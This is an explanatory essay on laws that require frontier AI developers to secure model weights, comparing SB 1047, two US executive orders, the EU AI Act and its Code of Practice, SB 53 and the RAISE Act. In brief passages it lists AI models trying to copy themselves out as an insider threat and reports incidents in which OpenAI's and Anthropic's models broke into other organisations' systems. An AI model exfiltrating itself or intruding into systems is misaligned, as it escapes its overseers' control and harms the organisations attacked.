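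A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations by a chip) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have the stronger security in operation (*D*) before the first checkpoint. It would have let them choose when to begin the work (*C*), but a company whose upgrade took 180 days would have had to start 180 days before the training run or postpone the run.

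Later, before releasing a covered model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, including ordinary internal deployment, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill therefore required the developer to secure the weights before anyone knew whether they were dangerous, which solves the main problem with company policies.

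The weak point of SB 1047 was the word "reasonable", because the bill named no security level and the "risks associated with the covered model" can only be forecast before training. A developer that expected a harmless model could have argued that ordinary security was appropriate. But it would have had to defend that argument, since the bill required yearly independent audits from 2026 and let the state's attorney general enforce its requirements. According to the law firm Pillsbury, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

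### The veto

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reasons included the burden on AI companies and California's lead in the field, according to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*.

He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. That is a fair objection to rules on how customers use a model, but a weak one to the duty to secure it, because a thief decides where to use a stolen model.

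Newsom also objected to the bill's trigger. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* quotes him as writing that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. This is partly right, but it is a better argument for also covering some small models than for leaving the large ones without a security requirement.

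### Why a law can use compute before training starts

The amount of computing in a training run follows from decisions the developer makes beforehand. For large language models, the standard estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust the weights. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.) A model with 500 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore needs

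6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

The developer needs both numbers to reserve chips and prepare data, so it knows well before the run that it will pass 10^26.

Because the trigger is planned compute, the duty can begin before training starts. If this run took 90 days at a steady pace and the duty began only once the developer had used 10^26 operations, the duty would begin on day 75. In the earlier 90-day example, the dangerous capability had already appeared by then, on day 50.

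A capability test can't trigger protection before training begins because there is no model to test yet. The developer can forecast capabilities from older models, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, but forecasts are much easier to dispute than a calculation of planned training compute. A regulator would find it hard to penalise a company for honestly underestimating its next model.

A rule based on planned compute also leaves some room for evasion. A developer might plan a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and extend it once training is going well. Under SB 1047's wording, the developer would then have missed a deadline that passed before the run was extended.

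### Compute is a poor measure of danger

The amount of computing says little about what a model can do, for at least three reasons.

- *Better algorithms.* Suppose training methods become three times as efficient each year (an invented rate). The model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations today will need 4 × 10^25 in a year, which is below SB 1047's line. After about two years and three months, it will also be below the 10^25 line that the European Union uses.
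- *Reinforcement learning.* The formula covers only pretraining. Later training can make a model much better at hacking or programming, and the developer may decide how much of it to do only after seeing early results.
- *Distillation.* A small model trained on a large one's answers can acquire some of its abilities cheaply. With 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, it needs only 3 × 10^24 operations. SB 1047 also covered "derivatives", but it defined these as copies of a covered model, which a newly trained small model is not.

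Supporters of a compute trigger can accept that it doesn't measure danger, because it only has to identify which developers must prepare. Capability evaluations can later determine how much protection a particular model needs. If the trigger applies to a harmless model, the developer can still use most of the security for the next one.

Missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. For general-purpose models this may be uncommon at first, since new abilities have usually appeared in the largest models before smaller ones caught up. A company that distils a small model from its own large one should also already have secure systems, but they protect the small model only if the company trains it on them. These points apply less well to specialised models, which may never have had a large predecessor. A law can set a lower threshold for those models, as one US executive order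 did for models trained on biological data.

Any fixed number will also go out of date. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million condition would have changed only with inflation. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run above takes about 83 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour it costs $167 million, but at any price below $1.20 the same run costs less than $100 million, and SB 1047 would not have covered the model.

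### Two American orders with opposite triggers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used compute to decide who had to report. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing "or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models. They had to report, on an ongoing basis:

- current or planned training, including the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process "against sophisticated threats";
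- who owned and possessed the weights, and the measures protecting them;
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

Until the Secretary set other conditions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster could complete a 10^26-operation training run in under 12 days, so the government would have known who had the hardware for such a run.

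Executive Order 14110 set no required level of security. A company that reported weak protection would still have met the order's reporting requirement, although officials could have pressured the company before training began. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from 2026, uses capability to determine which models it covers. It directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Developers can volunteer a model for assessment while it is still under development, and can give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The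 order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing.

The new trigger fits the danger more closely because it is based directly on hacking ability. But it can't protect a model's early checkpoints, because it applies only once there is a model to test. Developers will also find it hard to prepare for a classified threshold unless officials tell them what it is. The order's access arrangements call for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections, but they don't create a general duty to secure weights during training.

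### The European Union: protection from the start of pretraining

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these American orders. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requirement applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land.

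According to Freshfields, a law firm, recitals in the Act call for this protection throughout the model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), as PPC Land quotes them, define that lifecycle as beginning at "the start of the large pre-training run". The duty therefore covers the first checkpoint.

The Act doesn't specify what "adequate" means. The Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025 fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

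Signatories must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must include at least two groups:

- *Outsiders not working for a state.* The code describes an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million, and major attack infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.
- *Insiders.* These include senior managers, disgruntled employees, planted industrial spies, and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

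This corresponds roughly to RAND's SL3. The code doesn't require a specific SL, but signatories must report how far their measures follow guidance such as RAND's. The code covers states only as "other expected threat actors", so developers have some discretion over whether to plan for them. They have less discretion over insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic added an exclusion to its ASL-3 Security Standard for insiders who can get access to the weights. A Security Goal with the same exclusion would be hard to reconcile with the code.

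For unreleased weights, the code lists measures including a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encryption in storage and transit, limits on how fast data can leave, and background checks on people who might get access. It requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

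The register is important for timing, because a company can't finish an upgrade if it has lost track of an old checkpoint.

### Two ways the European duty can arrive late

The code allows signatories to stage their security measures "in line with the increase in model capabilities". This brings back the problem that the compute trigger was supposed to solve, because a developer could begin a run with light security and strengthen it only after testing shows that the model has improved.

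Other provisions reduce this problem by requiring developers to look ahead. The Security Goal must account for "expected" capabilities as well as current ones. Developers must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They must run light tests at set points during development and include a safety margin for weak elicitation and later improvement. If they can reasonably foresee that a model's risk will soon be unacceptable, they must take measures before they proceed. Together, these provisions ought to prevent developers from waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold before they secure it. But they set no minimum for how far ahead a developer must look, and a six-month forecast isn't enough for an upgrade that takes a year.

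The code also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model with publicly downloadable weights. This is reasonable for a finished model, but the code applies the comparison to individual versions. Read literally, it exempts early checkpoints of a very powerful model until the model overtakes the best open one during training. The developer has to notice when that happens. A company that relied on the exemption would then have to upgrade its security in the middle of a training run, while a company that already protects all its checkpoints would be unaffected.

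The AI Office also learns about security late. If a developer with no earlier framework realises on the first day of a 90-day run that it will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, four more weeks to finalise its safety framework, and five business days to submit it. The framework can therefore arrive around day 49, and it describes security only at a high level. The detailed account of the measures in use is due when the model goes on the market, which is too late to prevent a theft during training. Signatories must report a theft within five days of learning of it, so thefts they don't detect go unreported.

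### State laws that enforce the developer's own plan

On 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, which partly answers the objection to using compute as the measure. It covers developers that have started training a model and intend to use that much compute. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

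These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 therefore covers weights before release, but it sets no required level of security and no date by which developers must have security in place.

A framework that promised SL4 security before every training run would comply, and one that promised to decide on stronger security after a test result might too. Google's framework calls for mitigations "where appropriate", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission to make the change.

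SB 53 makes the plan enforceable. When Anthropic or OpenAI failed to follow part of a voluntary policy, the main consequence was criticism. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the penalty in SB 1047, which was up to 10% of the cost of training compute and would have been up to $16.7 million for the $167 million run above. SB 53's penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a strict plan is easier to break than a vague one.

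The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to have a written protocol, with reasonable cybersecurity protections against sophisticated attackers, before deploying a model. Training and evaluation didn't count as deployment, so the weights could have existed for months before the requirement applied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

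The table compares the rules by when protection of the weights is due and who decides how strong it must be.

| Rule | Trigger | Protection due | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Before training | The law, as "reasonable" protection |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | 10^26 operations | No duty to protect, only to report | Nobody |
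| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Classified test of hacking ability | No general duty | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code (in force) | 10^25 operations, used or expected | From the start of pretraining | The Act, as "adequate"; the code names the minimum attackers |
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 operations, used or intended | When the developer's plan calls for it | The developer |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to SB 53 | When the developer's plan calls for it | The developer |

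### The first official questions about security

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The other concerned safety and security, including how developers protect their models against "physical, human and AI-related risks".

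The Commission didn't name the recipients of the requests at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests followed the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

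A request for information is an early step in an investigation and doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. An evaluation would show what the model can do but not how well the company protects the weights, so the Commission depends heavily on documents to assess weight security. It can fine a company for inadequate security by up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than SB 53 allows for a single violation. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone over weight security so far.

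Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts also disagree about whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act regulates developers that place models on the European market, and some of the models involved were unreleased. The same doubt affects weight security, because the Act may never apply to a model that its developer trains and uses only internally, even though the model's lifecycle has begun.

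Neither the AI Office's security questions nor the companies' answers are public. The AI Office sent its requests the same week OpenAI restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra, but outsiders can't tell whether the office asked how OpenAI was protecting the checkpoints from that run.
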